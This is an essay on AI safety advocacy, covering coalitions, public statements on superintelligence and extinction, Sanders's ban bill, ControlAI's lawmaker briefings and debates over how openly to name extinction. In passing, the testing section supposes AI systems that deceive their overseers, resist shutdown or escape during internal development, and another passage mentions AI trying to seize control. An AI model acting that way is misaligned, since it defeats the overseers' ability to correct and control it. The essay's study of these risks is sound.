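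Zabel raised several objections herself. She knew of relatively few people who worked full-time on AI or biosecurity because of the existential risk argument alone. That is weak evidence against her view, since the movement had mostly recruited through effective altruism. Some people particularly wanted those close to powerful technology to have altruistic values that extend to the whole world. And if the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, recruits who cared only about human survival might be of little help.

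A commenter added that effective altruists' priorities had changed a great deal. If they had replaced their principles with a fixed argument for one cause in the early 2010s, they might have taken much longer to notice AI. MacAskill prefers promoting goals over means for a similar reason.

These objections apply to some jobs more than others. Someone who decides which research to fund has to change course when the evidence changes, and shared principles help with that. A lawyer who drafts a bill or a presenter who makes a video can do excellent work without them. The objections apply even less to allies who never join the staff. The label may not be much of an obstacle, since the British public rated effective altruism about as highly as climate action. Zabel worried more that the ideas themselves put off people who would otherwise have done the work.

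### What a single sentence can do

The May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk tested how many people would sign a text that said very little. In 22 words, it said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

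The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble said that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. It named no remedy, so executives could sign it and go on building the systems it warned about. It was useless as a restraint on them, but their signatures made it much harder to claim that only outsiders feared extinction.

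The blogger Zvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's purpose is to create common knowledge. Many researchers may privately share a fear while each believes that few others do. From a public list of signatories, they can all learn what the others think and that the others know it too.

Whether a statement gathers signatures can depend on very few people. Suppose ten researchers agree with a statement but differ in how many colleagues must sign before they will. One needs none, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to nine. Each signature prompts the next, and all ten sign. Now suppose the researcher who needed one colleague needs two instead. The list stops at one name, although opinion in the group has hardly changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978. An organiser can avoid it by asking each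 researcher privately how many colleagues they need, then publishing all ten names at once, since a list of ten would satisfy everyone.

Conditional promises of this kind are one suggestion in *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, a LessWrong post co-written by a user called Ishual. The writers had circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, but some researchers who agreed with it declined to sign. Some objected to an ambiguous term, others wanted the statement to mention their own main concern, and a few feared wasting the field's limited political capital. The writers replied that nearly everyone would prefer different wording, and that each addition would make the text less acceptable to somebody else. But they accepted that people shouldn't sign a statement that misrepresents their views.

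One commenter thought the writers should probably have asked the people they most wanted what they would sign before writing the sentence. Another commenter, who had privately circulated the next major statement, said its organisers had secured some of the big names before it reached him.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

That statement came out on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, asked people to support "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Unlike the extinction statement, the text named a remedy, but it set no date and proposed no way to enforce the ban.

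The signatories had very different reasons for supporting the prohibition, and none of them had to accept the others'. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several of them. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama, both signed.

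The statement also attracted two donors who had held off on other calls to pause AI, and *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why they supported this one. Nate Soares would have written a different statement, according to Zvi, but signed to avoid a quarrel over small differences.

The statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported over 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. The text reached well beyond the few hundred experts who sign most such letters, but these counts don't measure how many signers changed their minds or would do anything beyond signing.

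The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed even wider support, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He based this on a poll in which only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. In the same poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The other 31% did not choose the status quo, but they did not necessarily support the statement.

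Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, thought the statement was counterproductive because its signers hadn't said how a prohibition would work. In his view, any workable version would need a global body with enormous power, and people would be much less willing to sign that. In Zvi's account of the replies, Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they share a value and then devise a plan. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to end child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had settled who counted as a child. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police than superintelligence.

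Even the conditions for lifting the ban caused disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, assumed the organisers had included them as a concession to people like Ball. But Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He worried about the requirement to prove safety first, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Zvi doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

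Ball is right that the statement was partly ambiguous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", while Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter. This resembles Sunstein's case of people who agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. Researchers have since proposed an international agreement that could delay superintelligence for decades, but nobody knows how many of the statement's signatories would sign it.

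Detailed demands can hurt even people who refuse to sign them, because opponents can hold the text's mistakes against them too. Zvi did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, but he was glad at the time that it existed, which he came to regret. He writes that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if every such person had wanted that particular pause.

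### Thirty-three principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles, asks its supporters to accept far more. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that partners wrote it in a series of workshops, then met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. By the latest count, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed. Supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

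Only seven of the principles come under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". One of these repeats the October demand on superintelligence almost word for word, and another would require an off switch for powerful systems. The principles outside that heading deal with monopolies, children, privacy, labelling and legal liability. This is frame extension on a large scale. A teachers' union can find its own concerns in the text, but an advocate who signs out of concern about extinction must also oppose legal personhood for AI, which may be difficult for some effective altruists who take the possibility of AI welfare seriously.

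A long list of supporters can hide differences in what they support. Hardin names the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour federation, as an organisational supporter. In a separate statement, the institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and endorses their five headings. It does not mention the prohibition on superintelligence, and it adds eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in research. A campaigner who told a senator that the AFL-CIO backed a ban on superintelligence would be overstating its position.

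Agreement falls as the principles become more specific. In the Future of Life Institute's polling, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. The second figure is still high, but it includes many people who have probably never considered what they would have to give up under such a law.

Humans First, a political group, appears to organise allies by political side. Alex McCoy is its head of left coalition, which suggests that someone else works with the right. A union member and a conservative churchgoer could then campaign for the same law without attending the same meeting. Transformer argues that established AI safety advocates will have to give up some control of their story if they want such allies. The drawback is that each side will hear a different account of the campaign's purpose, and the leaders will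 have to make sure that both accounts are true.

### One stage and two policies on China

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly drew nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes an audience and speakers who would rarely meet elsewhere, including clergy of several denominations, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers," but added that he wouldn't let the companies do whatever they wanted.

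Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed that technology executives have too much power. They disagreed about China, which may matter most if preventing superintelligence depends on an international agreement. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The United States could in principle offer to lift chip restrictions in exchange for a treaty, but Bannon wanted the separation to be permanent, which would give Beijing little reason to sign.

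Support for stronger controls spread after the event, though mostly among Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes", Common Dreams reported. He also accused the Trump administration of trading a free hand on AI for campaign money, an accusation unlikely to win over many Republicans.

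On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a pause on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules
- federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems
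- up to 20 years in prison for some violations

Sanders had already planned the bill when he spoke at the Assembly, so the event can't take credit for it.

AI company staff had made a joint appeal that July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and now several current employees endorsed this specific law. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. People who risk their careers by signing give a stronger signal than celebrities, but they can't supply votes in Congress.

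Drafting a law also exposed differences that the October statement had hidden. The statement covered AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system could meet the bill's definition long before it met the statement's. The statement also allowed the prohibition to end, while the bill's ban is permanent. Someone could therefore sign the statement and consistently oppose the bill.

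Republican leaders did not follow Bannon. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax the day before the Assembly, and a week later he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He seemed not to know the word's technical meaning. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies should police their own safety and that a moratorium would let China overtake America.

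Some conservatives outside government share the fear of AI but distrust sweeping regulation. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column in The Blaze, disputes almost nothing in Sanders's warnings about lost jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies, but it argues that sweeping regulation usually creates more problems than it solves. The Assembly could demonstrate agreement about the danger, but it didn't give a Republican lawmaker a bill that fits this outlook.

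### Why coalitions form and break up

The timing fits Suzanne Staggenborg's 1986 study of American abortion-rights groups, which found that organisations join forces when an unusual threat or opportunity puts groups that act alone at a disadvantage. Once the urgency passes, they return to competing for money, members and credit, and their ideological differences become harder to ignore. The warnings of September 2026 provided such a threat, and the midterm elections provided an opportunity.

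Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where environmentalists marched with trade unions. They distinguished coalitions that organise a single event from lasting ones, which need rules for making decisions and partners who commit resources in advance. In a 2017 review, Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos found that existing social ties, compatible beliefs, money and the political environment also help determine whether coalitions form. The institute's repeated workshops may turn out to be more useful than the Assembly, which was a single event, because people who already know each other can call each other when a bill needs votes.

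Partners also leave when they get what they wanted. The House was due to vote in September on a bill to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. If such a law satisfies the people fighting data centres, a campaign that counted them as opponents of superintelligence may lose many of them.

Politicians can exploit a simple demand too. In the early 1980s, the American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Churches, unions and town meetings supported it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, then voted later that month to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Because the resolution did not block any particular weapon, members could vote for both measures and please both the movement and the Pentagon.

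### Finding a policy for three partners

Suppose a union, a parents' group and a campaign against extinction want to back the same bill. The groups and their reactions to other policies are invented, but the demands below come from the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement.

The union demands bargaining rights over AI at work, transparency about how employers use it, and a voice for workers in its development. The parents want to outlaw chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, have chatbots tested for their effect on suicidal thoughts, and hold companies legally responsible for harm. The extinction campaign demands a ban on superintelligence, an off switch, and independent oversight with the power to stop a system.

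No demand is on all three lists. To find common ground, the partners can propose policies and ask each group whether it wants, accepts or opposes each one. A group accepts a policy if it would sign a statement supporting it but would not spend its members' time on it.

| Policy | Union | Parents | Extinction campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining rights over AI at work | Wants | Accepts | Accepts |
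| Ban on manipulative chatbots for children | Accepts | Wants | Accepts |
| Halt to large data centres | Opposes | Accepts | Wants |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Accepts | Accepts | Wants |
| Independent testing, with power to block a system | Wants | Wants | Wants |

The union opposes the halt because some of its members build data centres, so the three groups can't campaign for it together. They could endorse three other policies in a joint statement, but each policy has only one group that would work hard for it. All three groups would campaign for independent testing. The union wants inspectors to find out how a system affects jobs and working conditions, the parents want them to check how it treats a distressed teenager, and the extinction campaign wants to know whether it deceives its overseers or resists being shut down.

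The partners still have to agree on when the tests happen. Tests before a product goes on sale would satisfy the union and the parents. They wouldn't satisfy the extinction campaign, since a dangerous system could escape while a company is still developing it or using it internally. The campaign should therefore insist that the bill also cover systems that nobody outside the company uses. The other partners give up little at first by supporting this, but AI companies will probably fight it harder than the rest of the bill. The companies might offer to accept tests for children's safety if lawmakers drop the internal tests, and the parents would be tempted to agree.

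The partners should agree in advance whether any of them may accept such an offer alone. The extinction campaign should also keep pressing for the prohibition under its own name, because inspectors can block a dangerous system only if they recognise the danger.

### Inheriting a partner's enemies

In the late nineteenth century the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, brought American suffragists a large organised following. It also helped turn the liquor industry against them. Brewers expected women to vote for prohibition, so they funded campaigns against women's suffrage.

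Similarly, advocates who share a stage with Bannon may have to explain his demand to expel Chinese nationals when they talk to the Chinese researchers they work with, or to any Chinese official they hope to persuade. A Republican who shares a stage with Sanders has to answer for Sanders's remark that Trump's ignorance of AI is "truly embarrassing". The organisers can tell reporters that speakers represent only themselves, but few viewers of a short clip will see that disclaimer.

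The AI safety movement's reputation can also hurt its partners. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil". Industry-backed political committees claim that the movement promotes rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included some of the movement's main donors. Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "a real risk" of many people in the movement being "too cozy with AI companies". A union negotiating with those companies has good reason to ask about such ties before it signs anything.

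### The quarrel with researchers on present harms

Some of the people best placed to help with nearer harms have been among the movement's harshest critics. The pause letter of March 2023 cited a well-known paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues on the dangers of language models. The four published a reply accusing the letter's organisers of dwelling on imaginary future minds and ignoring the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

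Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into opposing camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. She thinks this weakens the response to AI's effects on civil rights. Her complaint is about how donors and officials behave, so the finding that extinction headlines don't distract the public from immediate harms doesn't rebut it.

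A jointly written text can bring in some critics. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, dismissed talk of extinction in 2023 but later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration addresses workers, privacy and corporate power throughout, which probably helped. This cooperation is more likely to last if the extinction campaigners also spend money and effort on those issues, because otherwise the critics will conclude that the movement only wanted their names.

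### People nobody chose as partners

Loose affiliation also attracts people no organiser would have accepted. The man arrested over the firebomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. According to Transformer, police arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

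Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on the inflammatory language of "doomers". His company was a target and has an interest in discrediting its critics, but advocates can't dismiss the concern just because he raised it. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against them is self-defence. We can't tell from a single case how often that happens, or whether this man would have found another reason. Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection to him.

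Many people outside the movement cheered the attack online. Transformer therefore suggests that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could direct anger into political action. This is plausible, since people with a realistic way to influence events have less reason to despair. But nobody has tested the idea, and a larger movement will also include more people whom its organisers have never met.

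Organisers' options depend on the form of cooperation. They can remove a name from a petition or ban an account from a chat group, but they usually know almost nothing about the person behind it. A membership organisation can require people to reject violence when they join, get to know them at meetings, and expel anyone who makes threats.

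## How open should advocates be about why they care?

Suppose a campaigner who expects superintelligence to kill everyone spends her ten minutes with a senator talking about chatbots and children. She also cares about children, so whether she has misled the senator depends on what she says about her main reason for campaigning, and when. Advocates often oversimplify this as a choice between honesty and effectiveness, grouping together practices that listeners would judge very differently.

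### From emphasis to falsehood

Advocates can choose what to stress (emphasis) and what to say first (order). They can also leave out their main reason (omission), hide it from someone who asks (concealment), or give a reason they don't have (falsehood). To tell harmless cases from harmful ones, they can ask whether listeners would feel misled if they learned the advocates' full reasons.

| Practice | Example | Would listeners feel misled? |
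|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | A statement for lawmakers mentions extinction, then argues from national security | Hardly, since both are in the text |
| Order | Engagious's script began with jobs and came to the threat to humanity later | Not if they stayed to the end |
| Omission | A dinner guest who fears superintelligence tells a politician only that AI might help Iran's nuclear programme | Some would |
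| Concealment (invented) | A parent asks a child-safety campaigner what else about AI worries her, and she changes the subject | Most would |
| Falsehood (invented) | A campaigner says she joined because AI took her brother's job, when she joined out of fear of extinction | Almost all would |

The jobs advert with the disputed 75% figure raises a separate problem, because people can be completely open about their motives and still make false claims about AI.

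Omission is the hardest case. Nobody lists all their reasons, and a parent who signs a petition for age limits on chatbots will get age limits whatever the organiser fears most. But a parent who joins the campaign's board would want to know if the organiser would give up the age limits in exchange for tests of advanced systems. Advocates should therefore be more open with people they ask more of. They can leave much out of a leaflet that they should tell a coalition partner before the first joint press release.

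The test's weakness is that some people would feel misled by almost anything because they dislike effective altruists so much. Advocates can't let them set the standard. A small trial would help, in which the campaign shows its leaflet to twenty outsiders, tells them what it left out, and asks whether they mind.

### The case for naming extinction

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people who worry about AI to say what they believe, especially if they work in policy. His first argument is that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an advocate is visibly embarrassed to bring up extinction, listeners learn to see the idea as embarrassing. They are more likely to consider it if she treats it as a serious danger that leading scientists also fear.

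His second argument is that people notice evasion. Someone who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual safety reports, so a politician who hears both the fear and the request may suspect that one of them is insincere.

Soares illustrates this with a dinner in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

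Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message, and he doesn't object to politeness. He thinks an advocate can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain her reasons, and work with him in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. But she shouldn't say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention if she thinks the chance is large. One commenter added that people often hear arguments from tiny probabilities and have learned to ignore them.

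Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courageous statements were mostly about what the speaker thinks, while in several of his cowardly ones the speaker told the listener what to think ("we can all agree"). Listeners may simply prefer people who leave them room to disagree.

On the website of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against campaigning on other harms instead:

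- People are good at spotting dishonesty, and advocates argue badly for causes they privately consider secondary.
- Evasion is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations with officials have gone better than attempts to redirect them to subjects such as deepfakes.
- The remedies for other harms mostly don't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the main one.

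The argument about dishonesty is convincing when an advocate hides her view or invents another. It is much weaker against someone who starts with jobs, believes what she says about them, and mentions extinction ten minutes later. The argument about time depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, which Soares admits he doesn't know. He and Yudkowsky also say they have no expertise in politics.

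Their main evidence is how the book was received. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. The qualified endorsement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. His reaction supports Soares in one respect, since frankness evidently didn't drive away someone who disagreed.

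But people who agree to read a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more receptive than most. Soares also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet endorse it publicly. Politicians may welcome frankness in private but still worry about how voters would react.

A PauseAI organiser who replied to the post had tried recruiting people through other issues, expecting them to start caring about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But recruiting them was harder than expected. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, which had about 80,000 members, and nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

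The organiser now wants extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs and speeches also explained why the commitments mattered for survival. The organiser's experience is useful field evidence, but the organiser doesn't know why the earlier attempts failed. Artists may have ignored PauseAI because a stranger was asking them for something, and a union asking its own members might have done better.

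### A failed bill, read in two ways

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to write stronger rules, but they didn't. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that his advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares thought the opposite. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big companies. Soares took these remarks to mean that politicians had not understood what the bill was for. He concedes that he and his friend each read the result as support for what they already believed.

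Soares undersells the bill when he describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual reports, since it also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and a bill written purely around extinction would probably have drawn the same objection.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made several objections in the replies. He thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. He also attributed the shift in Washington opinion almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. If so, blunt speakers may be taking credit for a change that would have happened anyway. He thought the dinner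 showed which beliefs about AI politicians welcome, not how to express them.

Shlegeris agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but he warned them not to treat a contested claim as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and may no longer feel free to ask why anyone would believe it. Shlegeris prefers to signal which of his claims are easier to accept. For example, it is easier to accept that AI will matter enormously than that an AI might try to seize control.

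Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, before much of the recent progress. He recalled telling the bill's drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for public debate, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. He and Shlegeris partly disagree about what a bill is for. A drafter who wants a law this year has good reason to avoid controversy, but one who expects the bill to fail may prefer that it teach the public something.

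Some commenters raised problems that better delivery would not solve. One pointed out that experienced politicians have seen many laws do things their sponsors never intended, so telling Cruz that a bill is about extinction would not settle his worry about China. Another, who put the chance of disaster closer to 25% than 90%, didn't think he could honestly call for AI development to stop without saying what kind of stop he meant. He compared people who make such calls to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule and got a revolution that many of them regretted. To be open, someone with his views would have to admit doubts about the remedy as well as fear of the danger.

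Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, argued that advocates should call the people who build advanced AI evil, because otherwise the public would conclude that the advocates didn't mean what they said. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that the thread, in which someone had brought up Adolf Eichmann, did not make him want to talk to people with such views. Advocates can explain why they are afraid without condemning everyone who builds AI.

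### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has the largest record of what happens when advocates mention extinction to politicians. Starting in late 2024, its staff contacted British parliamentarians, mostly without introductions, and asked those they met to sign a three-paragraph statement. In the first paragraph, signatories report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, they assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and in the third they call for binding British regulation of the most powerful AI.

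García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that in the first few months, up to mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About four in five knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and one in three of those briefed signed.

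Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that more than 110 British lawmakers had given their support. The 279 include lawmakers in other countries, such as Canada and Germany, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a meaningful support rate. About one in two of the British lawmakers briefed went on to sign.

More than 100 lawmakers from across the political spectrum have signed ControlAI's statement, which includes the word "extinction". When ControlAI first showed it to several MPs and parliamentary staff, they all warned that nobody would sign anything containing that word, García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. These insiders knew Parliament far better than ControlAI did, but like the campaign professionals whom Broockman and colleagues tested, they were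 poor judges of what would persuade people.

The signatures can't show that naming extinction works better than a milder opening, because ControlAI asked everyone to sign the same statement. Two in three lawmakers might have signed a statement about national security alone, or only one in ten might have. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI may also be more worried about it than those who ignore the email. García Martínez notes that politicians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she puts more weight on signatures and introductions to colleagues than on compliments.

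It is also unclear how many signers believe in the danger themselves. The statement's first paragraph only reports what experts have said, which is true whatever the signer thinks about extinction. García Martínez introduces the subject in a similar way. If she announced that AI could cause extinction, a lawmaker would ask her to prove it, and she doesn't think a policy adviser has the standing to do so. Instead, she first shows lawmakers the 2023 statement and its signatories, then explains the reasons. She hides nothing by doing this, but her approach differs from Soares's advice to speak from one's own conviction.

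The change in the signing rate is a further sign that the message wasn't the only cause. If ControlAI counted both figures in the same way, the share of lawmakers who signed after a briefing rose from one in three to one in two while the statement stayed the same. García Martínez reports that progress became easier after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and signing no longer looked risky. She also credits outside events, such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

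ControlAI could have run a randomised comparison, but it would not have been very precise. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff. If ControlAI had opened half of the 126 with extinction and half with national security, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more in the share who signed.

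### An assessment by friends

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-writer, is the most detailed outside assessment. Both writers are members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this at the top, so readers can decide how much to discount the praise that follows.

A comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on British lawmakers. Of the other campaigns, the comparison found that only two had matched that speed: the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act. Both had more money and better connections.

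Some of this advantage comes from counting parliamentarians who aren't MPs. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that lgonza considers ControlAI's closest counterpart, recruited 192 in five and a half years, also 35 a year, with only one or two people working on Parliament. ControlAI's overall rate also depends on the start date. The assessment counts sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024, which would lower the rate from 94 signatories a year to about 75.

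According to lgonza, ControlAI also began without the advantages that other campaigns had, such as insider founders, public sympathy or famous supporters. This is mostly fair, but García Martínez brought the 2023 statement, with its famous signatories, to her meetings, along with a poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Few campaigns start with such material, even those with better-connected founders.

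More than a third of the 125 lawmakers probably signed without a briefing. The assessment gives a signing rate of 48.5% for lawmakers who had not yet offered support when ControlAI met them. If all of the roughly 160 meetings were of that kind, they produced about 78 signatures. Some of the unbriefed lawmakers may have followed colleagues, and lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

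The assessment acknowledges that it can't establish how many lawmakers would have reached similar views without ControlAI, and it stresses that signatures are not laws. It still calls ControlAI "the major contributor" to British lawmakers speaking out, on the grounds that no other country is known to have had so many do so. This claim is plausible, but Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test AI systems, so its politicians may have been easier to interest.

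The campaign has produced results beyond signatures. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, and in March MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that London politicians increasingly thought AI should be recognised this way, and that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the effort through ControlAI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, though bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

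Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted, raises a question about openness. The original statement that lawmakers signed calls for binding regulation and doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez writes that ControlAI turned the conversation to prohibition as the lawmakers came to understand the subject. A lawmaker who learned this only from the newspaper might feel that the campaign had used her name for something she hadn't agreed to. She would have no complaint if ControlAI had told her at the first meeting that it eventually hoped to win a ban.

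### The case for beginning elsewhere

An advocate who begins with jobs or children may show her listeners more respect than one who begins with extinction. Laws bind everyone, including people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, and those people deserve reasons they can accept. A warehouse worker may reasonably care more about whether a machine will set her shifts than about a danger that experts dispute, and telling her what a law would do for her addresses that concern.

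The philosopher John Rawls thought people could argue from premises they don't share, as long as they were open about it. An atheist could try to persuade a Christian that Christian teaching supports religious toleration, but Rawls asked him to explain what he was doing and say that he did not hold those beliefs. By this standard, an advocate who has no strong view about bargaining rights may tell a union how an AI law would protect those rights, but she shouldn't pretend that they are why she supports the law.

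Advocates usually won't need to pretend, because many have several sincere concerns. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly disrupt her children's careers, and has a 5% chance of killing them, could honestly begin with either. If she always had to start with extinction because it sounds more courageous, she would misrepresent her own views. Her campaign partners don't need to share her fears, since people can agree on a law without agreeing on why they support it.

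There is also a practical case for not opening with extinction. A biomedicine graduate who had discovered the subject through the 2023 statement on extinction made it in a reply to Soares. He thought most people would stare blankly if told that AI could take the planet apart, and that years of failed protests had made them tired of dire warnings. He suggested starting with job losses, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people can already see them. The PauseAI organiser answered him with the account of failed recruitment, and the graduate later wrote that it had moved him slightly away from his original position.

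The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends a similar order, in which people start with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, then ask what the other person thinks and point to real incidents. It also recommends that they describe how they came to be worried instead of reciting a script, because people shut down when someone treats them as a potential convert. The guide still recommends saying "human extinction" rather than "existential risk", because everyone understands "human extinction".

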